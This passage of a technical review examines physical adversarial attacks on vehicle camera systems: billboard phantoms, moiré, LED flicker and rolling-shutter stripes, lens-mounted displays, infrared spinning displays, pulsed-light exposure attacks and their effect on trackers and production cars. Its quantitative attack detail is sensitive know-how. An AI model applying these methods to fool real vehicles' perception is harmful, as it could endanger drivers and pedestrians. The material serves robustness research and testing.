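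Automatic exposure partly corrects this as the car gets closer. Suppose the camera has a focal length of 1,200 pixel widths and a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, and sets *L*<sub>0</sub> to the average luminance of the frame. A 14 by 48 foot billboard fills about 1% of that frame at 60 metres and 11% at 20 metres. If its picture averages 150 cd/m², areas above 5% of the peak clip at 60 metres, but only areas above 31% do at 20 metres. The advertisement could look like a white rectangle at first and a recognisable picture two or three seconds later. The road around it would meanwhile get darker in the recording, which might make real pedestrians harder to detect. Carmakers weight the frame differently, so the distances would vary from car to car.

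Many vehicle cameras use high-dynamic-range imaging, which extends their range by merging exposures of different lengths. The software takes dark areas from the long exposure and bright areas from the short one. If each exposure lasts a sixteenth as long as the one before, the clipping point in the night example rises from 5.4 to 87 and then to about 1,400 cd/m², so the third exposure captures the whole billboard. Such a camera would probably preserve a phantom stop sign that a simpler camera would lose, so better imaging can help the attacker. Pulsed LEDs complicate the merging because a light may be off during the short exposure.

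The image processor then has to fit a brightness range of more than a thousand to one into 256 levels. If it brightens or darkens each area according to its neighbours, the same patch will look different against a night sky than against a lit building. White balance also shifts the colours. The camera estimates the colour of the light in the scene and rescales red, green and blue to compensate, and a large coloured screen can bias that estimate. A pattern's maker would have to predict these changes for one particular camera or learn them from filmed examples, as Chahe and colleagues did with SIT-Net.

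### How much detail survives at a distance

A screen does not get dimmer per unit of area as a camera moves away, apart from the effect of haze. Its image covers fewer pixels, but each of those pixels receives the same amount of light. With a focal length of 1,200 pixel widths, the widths in the recording are:

| Distance | Stop sign 0.3 m wide on a screen | Spacing of LEDs 10 mm apart |
|---|---|---|
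| 60 m | 6 pixels | 0.2 pixels |
| 40 m | 9 pixels | 0.3 pixels |
| 20 m | 18 pixels | 0.6 pixels |
| 10 m | 36 pixels | 1.2 pixels |

At 20 metres, each camera pixel already covers nearly two LEDs in each direction, so the finest patterns would mostly disappear. The sign would have to be recognisable from 18 pixels.

Features narrower than a pixel get dimmer because the pixel averages them with the background. Something similar happens in the human eye. Sørensen had people walk towards a road sign that showed numbers in strokes one, two or three LEDs wide. They could read thicker and brighter strokes from farther away, and he concluded that the apparent luminance of thin strokes depends on their width.

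But the eye resolves finer detail than this camera. By Sørensen's rule of thumb, a person with normal sight can read a character 30 centimetres high from 210 metres. At that distance, the character would be less than two pixels high in the recording. People could therefore see a false sign on a billboard long before the camera had enough pixels to detect it, unless the sign appeared only when the car was close.

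*Fool the Stoplight* (2025) road-tested printed patches 40, 60 and 80 centimetres wide that made an automated vehicle's camera system read red traffic lights as green. The largest patch worked best, and the errors were reliable at medium distances. A patch twice as wide covers the same number of pixels at twice the distance, so larger patches should have some advantage. A full-sized billboard is far larger, but it usually stands farther from the object the attacker wants the car to misread.

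Viewing a screen from the side narrows its image. At 45 degrees from straight ahead, the picture is about 71% of its full width, and at 60 degrees it is half. If a billboard faces along the road from ten metres to the side of the car's path, the viewing angle grows from less than 10 degrees when the car is 60 metres away along the road to 45 degrees when it is ten metres away. The picture therefore gains pixels in height faster than in width as the car approaches. Huang and colleagues explain that some LCDs also look dimmer from the side because they contain films that concentrate light straight ahead.

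### False bands from overlapping grids

A camera can also record patterns that the screen does not show. The screen is a grid of LEDs and the camera's sensor is a grid of pixels. When the pixels sample the LEDs too coarsely, the recording contains false bands called moiré. In the example above, each camera pixel spans 1.67 LEDs at 20 metres. A pattern that repeats 1.67 times per pixel gives the same readings, when sampled once per pixel, as one that repeats 0.33 times, so the camera records bands that repeat every three pixels.

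The false pattern's frequency is the difference between the number of LEDs per pixel and the nearest whole number. At 23 metres there are 1.92 LEDs per pixel and the bands repeat every 12 pixels, but at 24 metres there are exactly two and the bands vanish. Driving a few metres can therefore change the bands completely, which makes them hard for an attacker to use and for a tester to reproduce.

The lens and the area of each pixel blur neighbouring LEDs together, so moiré is weak when several LEDs share a pixel and stronger when their spacing is one to two pixels. This stronger range is roughly 6 to 12 metres from this camera for LEDs 10 mm apart, and 12 to 24 metres for the road sign in Sørensen's first tests, which had a 20 mm spacing. Coloured bands can continue at closer range, because a typical sensor measures red and blue only at every other pixel in each direction.

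Niu, Guo and Wang (2021), in *Moiré Attack (MA)*, tested whether these bands can mislead a neural network. They photographed four screens, including an outdoor LCD, with three cameras from angles between 30 and 145 degrees. Some of the photographs caused wrong labels, but the paper reports no error rate for the photographs, so this test shows only that such errors occur.

Their much-quoted success rates come from a simulation. Software imitated an LCD's coloured subpixels, a tilted camera and the sensor's colour filters, then added noise to the sensor's readings. An algorithm then adjusted the noise until the network, which gives one label to a whole image, made a mistake. With changes of at most 4 on the 255-point scale, the attack produced a wrong label for every image and the chosen label, "hen", for 97%.

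Someone who controls a billboard cannot adjust the noise inside a car's camera. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that this noise is hard to control and that a targeted attack may be difficult in practice. They do not report an error rate for simulated moiré without the optimised noise, so it is unclear how many of the errors the moiré bands cause by themselves. The bands may cause many of them, since the altered images misled five other networks in 93% to 98% of cases, far more often than images made with ordinary noise attacks did. The tests did not involve an LED panel, a moving camera or a road.

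In *Through the Lens*, a later indoor study, Tariq, Heo and colleagues (2025) used phones to refilm videos from four monitors 35 centimetres away, then tested 15 programs that detect deepfakes (computer-faked videos of people). Refilming lowered the programs' performance by 10.7% on average and by 25.4% in the worst case. Software that removes moiré lowered accuracy further, perhaps because it also removed the faint traces that these programs look for. An object detector relies on coarser features, and moiré weakens with distance, so the loss on a road could be much smaller. The result is still a reason to test a moiré filter before adding it to a car.

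### A display in front of the lens

Han, Chan and colleagues (2023) avoided most problems of distance and daylight in *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* by putting the display next to the camera. Their device, EvilEye, consists of a 1.3-inch display and a beam splitter, a piece of glass that lets half the light through and reflects the other half. The camera records the road sign through the glass, with the display's reflection overlaid on it. The pattern consists of soft coloured dots because anything so close to the lens is too blurred for fine detail.

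The team displayed 10,000 random dot patterns and photographed each one. They also took a photograph with the display off and subtracted it to isolate the light from the dots. They then trained a neural network, TNet, to predict how a pattern would look to the camera, much as Chahe and colleagues did with SIT-Net. They used its predictions to optimise the dots' positions and colours for signs at various distances, angles and light levels.

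The physical tests used a Raspberry Pi camera and model signs three centimetres wide, placed up to 47 centimetres away, equivalent to 12 metres for a full-sized sign. A frame counted as a success for the attack if the classifier mislabelled the sign or, in tests of the two object detectors, if the detector missed a stop sign. The classifier mislabelled the sign in every frame from 120 to 600 lux, in 92.7% at 1,500 lux and in 88.7% at 3,000 lux. Outdoors, the attack on the detectors succeeded in nearly every frame up to 600 lux but weakened in brighter light.

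Han and colleagues also report a success rate above 80% at 60,000 lux, but for that test they put a dark filter in front of the display, which removed about 90% of the light from the scene and left the dots at full strength. The camera therefore received about as much light from the scene as it would at 6,000 lux without the filter. They had also pointed the camera towards the sun, so the side of the sign facing the camera may have been in shade. They kept exposure and white balance fixed throughout, whereas a car's camera would adjust both.

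None of these rates applies directly to a roadside screen. EvilEye adds light to the sign's own pixels, while a billboard can usually change only the pixels beside the sign. EvilEye also stays at a fixed distance from the lens, and its light competes with light from the scene inside the camera rather than with sunlight on the face of a panel. But EvilEye requires the attacker to attach something to the victim's car. Its method of learning a display's appearance from photographs is the part most likely to carry over to a roadside screen, though Han and colleagues say their patterns work only on the camera for which they made them.

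### What road tests have not measured

Calculating the contrast that the camera received requires the screen's peak luminance, its black level, its reflectance and the daylight on its face. No published road experiment with a screen appears to report all four. No road test seems to vary a screen's luminance while holding distance and content constant, or to record the camera's exposure settings and count how many of the screen's pixels clipped. The attack results also omit the spacing of a billboard's LEDs on the sensor, which determines the moiré.

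The nearest substitutes are tests with projectors. The signs that the Ben-Gurion team projected for the Mobileye worked best after dark, as expected if daylight reduces contrast. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) tested a projected pattern meant to hide a car from an object detector, varying projector strength, light level, distance and angle over 81 runs. It reported that the surrounding light had a fairly small effect and that the patterns were robust to varying light. However, the tests covered only 100 to 400 lux, and full sun is more than a hundred times as bright.

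Most of the missing numbers would be cheap to obtain. According to OAAA, an illuminance meter costs $100 to $1,000 and a luminance meter about $3,000. In Victoria, the Department of Transport and Planning can require operators to log a sign's luminance and the surrounding light at least every ten minutes and keep the records for a year. A production car's exposure settings are harder to get because they stay inside its camera system. An experimenter could mount a second camera beside the car's own and record the second camera's response, but the two might expose the same billboard differently.

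## How do refresh rate, exposure and shutter alter the recorded image?

An LED billboard that looks steady to a driver is usually switching on and off hundreds or thousands of times a second. Its controller dims the LEDs by pulse-width modulation, which varies the share of time each LED is on but not the strength of each pulse. The eye averages the pulses. A camera with a short exposure time records only the light emitted during that exposure, so the same billboard can come out bright in one frame and dark in the next.

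Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues explain in *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics* that this method allows a wide range of brightness and avoids the colour shifts that LEDs show at low current. Designers can choose almost any frequency above 90 Hz, where people no longer see the flicker, and they rarely consider cameras. Older mains-powered lamps cause less trouble because they flicker at a known rate. Where the mains runs at 60 Hz, an exposure of 8.33 milliseconds, or any multiple of it, always collects the same amount of light, but no single exposure time does this for every LED.

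Many LED panels light only a few of their rows at a time, in turn, so a very short exposure may record only part of the picture. The liquid crystal in an LCD holds the picture between redraws, but the backlight may pulse.

### Bands and gaps

A rolling shutter exposes the rows of the sensor one after another, so each row samples a different moment of the LED's cycle. The share of row *r*'s exposure during which the LED is on is

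*g*(*r*) = (1 / *t*<sub>exp</sub>) ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*, taken from *r* · *t*<sub>row</sub> to *r* · *t*<sub>row</sub> + *t*<sub>exp</sub>

Here *t*<sub>exp</sub> is the exposure time, *t*<sub>row</sub> is the delay between one row and the next, and *f*(*t*) is 1 while the LED is on and 0 while it is off.

Suppose an LED panel pulses 200 times a second and is on for 20% of the time, so it emits light for 1 ms in every 5 ms. The camera exposes each row for 0.5 ms. A row catches some of the panel's light if its exposure begins during the pulse or less than 0.5 ms before it. This window covers 1.5 ms of every 5 ms, so 30% of the rows catch some light and the other 70% record only daylight reflected from the panel. Only the 10% of rows whose exposure begins in the first half of the pulse receive the panel's light throughout their exposure. If the sensor takes 15 ms to read a whole frame, the panel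 completes three cycles in that time, so a screen that filled the frame would show about three bright bands.

A distant picture is more likely to vanish than to show bands. If the frame has 1,080 rows, the camera reads a false stop sign 18 rows high in 0.25 ms. The sign would be completely dark in 65% of frames, every row would receive some light in 25%, and the edge of a band would cut across it in the other 10%.

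The camera's frame rate also affects which rows are lit in each frame. At 30 frames a second, the panel completes six and two-thirds cycles between frames, so a given row catches light in at most one frame out of three. A tracker that requires three consecutive detections would not accept the sign. At 25 frames a second, exactly eight cycles pass, so the bands stay in the same place. A sign in a dark gap then stays dark until the car's movement shifts it to other rows.

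Small changes in a light's frequency can alter what the camera records. Wittpahl and colleagues point out that a light pulsing at 180 Hz looks constant to a camera running at 30 frames a second, while one at 180.5 Hz brightens and fades every two seconds. Sumner's *Describing and Sampling the LED Flicker Signal* (2020) traces both the bands within a frame and the flicker between frames to the point in the LED's cycle at which each exposure begins. In his simulated test of small patches, the camera never sampled a 318-degree stretch of the 360-degree cycle at 150 Hz. At 151 Hz, the largest unsampled stretch was 2.2 degrees. An experimenter who films a screen at only one frequency could therefore miss most of its effects.

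Pulses can also change the recorded colours. In an orange area, for example, the red and green LEDs might switch on together, red for 1 ms and green for 0.5 ms. A row exposed during the first half-millisecond records equal amounts of red and green, which make yellow, while a row exposed during the next half-millisecond records pure red. Some controllers reduce this effect by splitting each pulse into shorter ones and spreading them over the cycle.

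Flicker from ordinary lighting can disturb object detection. *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022) compared how many objects detectors found among motionless 3D models with and without fluorescent light. The difference was statistically significant at the 1% level. However, one detector's counts varied by up to 14% even without flicker, motion or video compression, so flicker was only part of the cause. The experiment also tested a lamp lighting the scene, not a display within it.

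### What a longer exposure costs

A camera can avoid the gaps by keeping each row exposed for at least one full LED cycle. The table applies this to the 200 Hz panel. For the last column, the car travels at 50 km/h, the screen is 20 metres ahead and 10 metres to the side, and the camera has a focal length of 1,200 pixel widths.

| Exposure time | Rows that catch no LED light | LED light caught by each row | Movement during exposure |
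|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | 70% | 0 to 0.5 ms | 0.2 pixels |
| 5 ms | 0% | 1 ms | 2.1 pixels |
| 11 ms | 0% | 2 to 3 ms | 4.6 pixels |

The longest exposure blurs the screen's image by 4.6 pixels, about a quarter of the width of a stop sign 18 pixels across. At ten metres, the blur would reach half the sign's width. The longest exposure also collects 22 times as much daylight as the shortest, which can saturate the sensor.

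Carmakers accept some of this blur because their cameras must record LED traffic lights and electronic road signs. *What is the LED Flicker Mitigation (LFM)?*, published by TIER IV, which makes cameras for automated driving, describes the usual remedy, an exposure long enough to catch at least one pulse of the LED. EN 12966, the European standard for variable road signs, specifies 90 Hz, so the exposure must last about 11 ms. The recorded brightness can still vary because some exposures catch more pulses than others. To keep the long exposure from saturating the image, TIER IV uses sensors whose pixels can hold more charge.

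Many automotive sensors already include flicker mitigation, often with proprietary algorithms, according to *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles*. An outsider may therefore not know how a particular car will record a billboard. Flicker mitigation makes both genuine road signs and phantoms on LED screens easier to read.

The risk of gaps also depends on the time of day. A billboard might emit 6,000 cd/m² by day and 300 at night, dimming only by pulse-width modulation from that daytime peak. In full sun it would be on nearly all the time, so even a short exposure would catch it. At night it would be on only 5% of the time, but the camera would probably use a long exposure. Gaps are more likely under a heavy overcast sky. At Victoria's limit of 700 cd/m² for such conditions, this billboard's LEDs would be on about 12% of the time, while the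 daylight could still be strong enough for a short exposure.

### How IEEE 2020-2024 measures flicker

The engineering association IEEE's standard for the image quality of vehicle cameras, IEEE 2020-2024, covers flicker among other subjects. IEEE published it in March 2025, almost nine years after approving the project (IEEE, 2025). The standard's working group developed three measures of flicker. Wittpahl and colleagues set out draft definitions of these measures in 2021, while the group was still revising them.

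The flicker modulation index measures how much the recorded light varies:

FMI = 100 × (*X*<sub>max</sub> − *X*<sub>min</sub>) / (*X*<sub>max</sub> + *X*<sub>min</sub>)

*X*<sub>max</sub> and *X*<sub>min</sub> are the highest and lowest signals the camera records from the light over the whole video. Without daylight, the 200 Hz panel scores 100 at an exposure of 0.5 ms, 0 at 5 ms and 20 at 11 ms. The 11 ms exposure scores worse than the 5 ms exposure because it covers 2.2 cycles, so some rows catch nearly three pulses' worth of light and others only two. In *A review of IEEE P2020 flicker metrics*, Deegan (2022) considers this index particularly useful for measuring banding in rolling-shutter cameras.

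The flicker detection index is the probability that the light stands out from its background by at least a chosen threshold. With an exposure of 0.5 ms and a threshold of 10%, the example panel would score about 0.3, because about 30% of exposures capture enough light. A score of 1 means the light is distinguishable in every frame.

The modulation mitigation probability is the chance that the recorded signal falls within a chosen tolerance of the level expected from a steady light. Wittpahl and colleagues found a problem with this definition when they simulated 24 combinations of LED and camera settings, because they had taken the expected level from an LED that stays on at full strength. An LED that is on 20% of the time sends the camera only a fifth as much light, so even a perfectly steady recording would fall outside the tolerance. The expected level has to match the pulsed light's average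 brightness.

These measures describe how a camera records a light, but they do not show whether a picture remains recognisable. For example, a phantom could exceed the detection threshold in every frame even though bands break up its outline.

### Stripes from a lamp

An attacker can produce bands deliberately. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents GhostStripe, which uses a flickering LED lamp, not a display, to light a real road sign. The lamp changes colour too fast for people to see, so the sign looks evenly lit. A rolling-shutter camera records coloured stripes across the sign, and these can make a classifier, the model that identifies the sign, misidentify it.

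Stripes are easy to produce in a single frame but hard to keep in place across frames. They roll up or down the sign if the lamp and camera run at slightly different rates, and the sign moves and grows in the frame as the car approaches. GhostStripe tracks the car with a roadside laser rangefinder and adjusts the flicker to match its movement. A second version adds a sensor on the power cable of the victim's camera to detect when each frame begins. This lets the attacker choose which wrong sign the classifier reports, but installing the sensor requires physical access to the car.

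For the road test, Guo and colleagues mounted a Leopard Imaging camera, which Baidu's Apollo driving platform uses in its reference design, in a car. They drove at about 10 km/h towards a stop sign on a partly cloudy day and recorded it from 32 to 10 metres away. The table shows how their own classifier, trained on German road signs, labelled the frames. These results are for stripes they designed with full access to the classifier.

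| Method | Frames with any wrong sign | Frames with the main or chosen wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Designed stripes without timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe without a sensor on the car | 81.5% | about 50% |
| GhostStripe with a sensor on the car | at least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

These are averages unless marked otherwise in the table. The study's headline rates of 94% and 97% come from the best runs of the two versions. The control with random stripes shows that an odd-looking sign was not enough to mislead the classifier.

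The version with the sensor worked best within 25 metres, and driving at 20 or 30 km/h made no clear difference. Give-way signs were harder to disguise than stop signs, perhaps because of their triangular shape. In a stationary test 16 metres away, the version without the sensor made the classifier misread a give-way sign in 54.8% of frames when the attacker had access to the classifier's internals, and in none without that access.

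Exposure time was a stricter limit. In an indoor model at one-tenth scale, the version with the sensor worked across the tested distances when the exposure was about 1.3 ms or shorter. At 2 ms it worked well only at distances equivalent to less than 17.5 metres, and at 4 ms the classifier never output the chosen sign. With a longer exposure, neighbouring rows collect much the same light, so the stripes blur together. Guo and colleagues argue that moving cars need exposures below 2 ms to avoid motion blur, but flicker mitigation can require exposures of about 11 ms, which should weaken the stripes considerably. A camera that merges long and short exposures might still preserve the stripes in the short one.

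Strong daylight also weakened the attack by overwhelming the lamp. The car was real, but the classifier did not control it. Guo and colleagues knew of no publicly available driving software that acted on signs it read from the road, so they could not test how a car would respond to the attack, even in simulation.

*Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the work with a software defence and tests on the model that locates signs in the frame. The original attack had barely affected that model. The paper also describes earlier rolling-shutter attacks that used lasers. In one, stripe patterns overlaid on recorded images made a detector miss up to 75% of objects. Those lasers had to hit the camera's lens, whereas GhostStripe's lamp only has to light the sign.

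### An infrared display in front of a sign

The main device in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* is a display with rotating blades that carry near-infrared LEDs. The moving lights draw a shape, as a spinning sparkler does. People cannot see this light, but many camera sensors detect it unless a filter blocks it. The experimenters placed the display in front of a road sign, and an infrared-sensitive camera recorded a bright, magenta-edged shape.

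This attack needs the opposite exposure from GhostStripe. The camera has to collect light for at least one full rotation, or it records only part of the shape:

*t*<sub>exp</sub> ≥ 1 / *f*<sub>rot</sub>

Here *f*<sub>rot</sub> is the number of rotations per second. In bright daylight, the camera's exposure would be too short for any practical rotation speed, so the method suits dim light.

The researchers used a small camera module with a Sony IMX708 sensor and no infrared filter. They filmed 30-second clips and counted the share of frames in which a classifier misread the sign. These are the indoor results for a full circle 30 centimetres across:

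| Sign and classifier | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, ConvNeXt small | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km/h, ResNet-50 | 3% | 77% | 100% | 56% |
| 30 km/h, ConvNeXt small | 4% | 84% | 100% | 100% |

Both classifiers identified every sign correctly when the blades turned with the LEDs off, so the light caused the errors. The most common wrong label was "no vehicles". In Germany that sign is an empty white disc with a red border, so a bright circle covering a sign's markings could easily resemble it.

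The attack was much weaker at close range. When ten other models processed the same stop-sign recordings, the circle misled eight of them in every frame at 20 metres, but at five metres it misled none in more than about 8% of frames. A car might therefore recognise the stop sign eventually, but at 50 km/h this would be too late, because braking alone takes more than ten metres.

In night tests lit by car headlamps, the circle succeeded in at least 73% of frames at every distance with the two classifiers in the table. The team also made five runs in an indoor car park, driving at up to 10 km/h towards a 30 km/h sign with a 15-centimetre version of the display on it. Seven classifiers misread the sign in 23% to 98% of frames, depending on the classifier and the run. An infrared filter in front of the same sensor removed the effect, so the results apply only to cameras without such a filter.

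The researchers also built a prototype with visible red, green and blue LEDs. Blue, cyan and magenta circles displayed in front of a stop sign caused errors in every frame at distances from 5 to 20 metres. Red circles never caused errors at 5 metres but always did at 20, and green and yellow circles were less reliable overall. People can see this version when it is lit, but its spinning blades look nearly transparent when it is off. Both versions cover part of the sign, which a roadside billboard cannot do.

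### Pulsed light against merged exposures

Cameras that merge exposures of different lengths have another weakness, because the merging software expects the light to stay the same throughout. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, exploited this with a pulsed lamp aimed at the camera. Their attack, FLASH, uses no display either. The extra light in exposure *b* is

*Q<sub>b</sub>* = *E* ∫ *p*(*t*) d*t*, taken over the time that exposure *b* lasts

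*E* is the strength of the lamp's light at the camera, and *p*(*t*) describes its pulses. Suppose a long exposure normally collects 160 units of light from a wall, and an exposure one-sixteenth as long collects 10. If a pulse adds 300 units to the long exposure only, the readings become 460 and 10. The wall may then appear too bright or too dark, depending on how the software combines them.

Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras indoors, with the lamp two metres away. They compared FLASH with steady light and with flashes at random frequencies, and counted a frame as extremely dark if it was at least 80% darker than the comparison. On an iPhone 16 Pro, 50.0% of frames were extremely dark relative to steady light and 24.9% relative to random flashes. On a Wyze security camera, the figures were 33.7% and 33.5%. Several other cameras mostly produced brighter frames.

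The seventh camera did not merge exposures, yet 27.0% of its frames were at least 50% darker than under steady light, and 30.3% were at least 50% darker than under random flashes, though few were extremely dark. Pulsed light can evidently disturb a camera even when it does not merge exposures. Room lighting suppressed the effect. At 239 lux, dimmer than many offices, the typical brightness change on the iPhone fell from about 60 levels to fewer than 5.

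The eighth camera was a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver assistance software OpenPilot. It was in a parked car, with the lamp three metres directly ahead. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, and at worst the cone's contrast with its background fell by 90.8%. A speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter instead, amid glare. During the attack, OpenPilot displayed neither the green path it normally showed nor the red one it showed when an object blocked the way.

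This last test had no steady-light control, only a comparison with the lamp off, so ordinary glare from a bright lamp three metres away might have caused some of the effects. Domeke and colleagues did not observe OpenPilot's internal decisions, and because the car was parked, they could not tell whether it would have braked or steered differently.

### When flicker hides a picture, and from whom

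The ordinary flicker of a billboard hides its picture from cameras, not from people. An exposure can miss the LEDs completely only if it is shorter than the dark part of their cycle:

*t*<sub>exp</sub> < (1 − *D*) / *f*

*D* is the share of time that the LEDs are on, and *f* is the number of times they pulse per second. For the 200 Hz panel, the limit is 4 ms. If the panel pulsed 3,840 times a second with the same *D*, the limit would fall to about 0.2 ms, and few exposures would be short enough to miss a pulse. Flicker is therefore most likely to weaken an adversarial image when the panel is dimmed and pulses slowly and the camera's exposure is short. An optimised patch is more vulnerable than a phantom because losing a few rows or shifting some colours can destroy its computed pattern.

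To hide a picture from people while a camera records it, an attacker must control the light's timing or wavelength. Someone who uploads an advertisement to a billboard normally controls only the video. A video at 60 frames a second can alternate between two pictures 30 times a second, which people would see as flicker. The owner of a purpose-built panel could switch faster, but a camera with a long exposure would then blend the pictures as the eye does. The stop sign that a Tesla detected after 416 ms was meant to go unnoticed because it appeared briefly, not because of the screen's refresh rate.

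Some people may see even fast flicker under some conditions. *elaTCSF* (2025), a paper that models human sensitivity to flicker, notes that LEDs may flicker visibly when dim or while changing brightness, and that current lighting standards do not fully account for how sensitivity varies with the lighting. Guo and colleagues inferred from its flicker rate that GhostStripe's lamp would look harmless, but left asking people whether they noticed anything suspicious to future work.

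## Does a fooled detector mean a fooled car?

An attack that fools the detector often does not fool the car. Most attack success rates are measured per camera frame, but a car acts on objects it has tracked over several frames, and only if it still has room to respond.

### Five frames in a row

Suppose a picture fools the detector in 70% of frames, and the car's software reacts only after five wrong frames in a row. If the result in each frame were independent of the others, the chance of fooling the detector throughout a given run of five frames would be 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17%.

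Frames are not independent, though. Neighbouring frames show almost the same view, so a picture that fools the detector in one will probably fool it in the next. In the extreme case, the picture works in every frame of 70% of approaches and in no frame of the rest. The chance of five successes in a row is then 70%, so 17% is far too low. But 17% can also be too high. If a flickering panel makes the attack fail in three of every ten frames, evenly spaced, the detector is never fooled for more than three frames in a row, and the chance of five is zero. The average success rate is 70% in all these cases, so an experimenter would have to publish the order of the successes as well as their share.

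A run of five frames can start at many points in one second of video at 30 frames a second, so at least one such run would occur 88% of the time even if the frames were independent.

Trackers also apply different thresholds for accepting an object and dropping it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings of two open driving platforms and one research system. Baidu's Apollo accepts an object after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses. Autoware.AI uses three and five, and the research system uses four and 40. At 20 frames a second, the research system would accept a false sign after detecting it for only a fifth of a second. It would drop a real sign only after two seconds of consecutive misses, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres.

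Planning rules, maps and other sensors can also stop some errors, and the car's motion limits the effect of others. At 50 km/h, a car travels 6.9 metres in 500 milliseconds and needs about 16 metres to stop, even when braking hard at 6 m/s². If it first detects a stop sign ten metres away, it cannot stop in time, whether the sign is real or false.

### Stop-sign attacks in a full driving system

Wang and colleagues tested whether printed patches that hide a stop sign from a detector would make a car drive past the sign. They chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, and filmed the altered signs outdoors from 45 to 4 metres away. They ran the videos through four detectors and recorded how often each detected the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They used these rates in a driving simulator, where a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers drove the car at 25, 30 and 35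 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h).

The car never crossed the stop line illegally. The table's second column gives the attack success rate that Wang and colleagues report. The third gives the result of the same calculation using their detection rates for an ordinary stop sign.

| Attack and detector | Altered sign missed | Ordinary sign missed | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
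| SIB, YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |

Much of the gap between 71% for the detector and 0% for the car comes from the way the success rate was calculated. YOLOv2 never detected the ordinary sign beyond 20 metres, so the attack was counted as a success there even though there was no detection to prevent. Across all distances, the attack raised the miss rate by only about five percentage points. The gap is therefore not strong evidence that the rest of a driving system corrects the detector's errors.

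The patches also failed at the distances where the car had to detect the sign. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and YOLOv3 still found the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The tracker always accepted the sign while there was still time to brake.

Some of the simulation's assumptions favoured the car. The simulator dropped detections at random within each distance range, which treats frames as independent and breaks up long runs of misses. The stopping distances also imply hard braking, at about 6 m/s². With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², a car travelling at 35 mph needs 36 metres to stop, so it has to detect the sign much earlier. When Wang and colleagues tested this case, the unmodified FTE attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's.

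### An attack designed around braking distance

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks. Earlier methods had trained their patches on all sign sizes equally, but an approaching car sees a small sign for much longer than a large one. If the sign's real width is *L*, the camera's focal length is *f* pixel widths, the car's speed is *v* and the camera takes *η* frames a second, the number of frames per pixel of sign width is

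d*F* / d*s* = *η L f* / (*v s*²)

Here *s* is the sign's width in pixels. A sign 20 pixels wide therefore gets four times as much weight as one 40 pixels wide. The new method, SysAdv, trains on sizes in these proportions. It also leaves out distances too great for the detector to find the sign or too short for the car to stop.

| Attack and detector | Success in frames, before → after | Violations after redesign |
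|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The redesign raised the violation rates from zero in every case to an average of about 70%. This was a much larger increase than in the per-frame success rates, because the new misses came when detection determined whether the car would brake. Getting the result for YOLOv5 at 25 mph also required an extra adjustment to make the pattern smoother.

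Each violation rate comes from only ten simulated runs. Wang and colleagues also say that they included only settings in which the car always obeyed the ordinary sign, which leaves out three combinations of detector and speed. That is hard to reconcile with their first set of tests, where they report no violations with an ordinary sign at any speed. They presented the study again as a poster in 2024, with the same results and no new experiment.

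The original finding of no violations does not hold for pedestrians. In the same simulator, an existing attack that hides a person with a printed T-shirt led to collisions in about 47% of runs before any redesign and about 82% after it.

### Production cars that remember signs

Several of the same researchers tested production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They did not reveal which four of these five models they used: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, so one recognised both.

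The team printed patterns from the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks, each computed on two substitute detectors, which gave 30 combinations of pattern, car and sign. They tested each combination by driving the car past the sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park. Two combinations, both involving a stop sign and the same car, hid the sign in all three runs. The other 28 never did, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar detectors.

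The experimenters found a possible reason for the many failures. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and then hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds. When they drove past the place where the sign had been, three of the four cars behaved as though it were still there. These cars had stored the sign and its location, whereas an ordinary tracker typically discards an object within three seconds of its disappearance.

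This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose an approach contains *m* periods, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack succeeds in period *j* with probability *f<sub>j</sub>*. If the periods are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are

*P*<sub>hide</sub> = ∏<sub>*j*</sub> *f<sub>j</sub>* and *P*<sub>fake</sub> = 1 − ∏<sub>*j*</sub> (1 − *f<sub>j</sub>*)

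If an attack has a 70% success rate in each of five periods, it hides a sign 17% of the time and fakes one 99.8% of the time. The study applied this calculation to measured rates for SIB patterns on unfamiliar detectors and estimated success rates of 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for faking one.

These estimates assume independence. The road tests give some reason to doubt that assumption, since every combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three. But three runs are few, and an attack that works 40% of the time would fail all three about one time in five.

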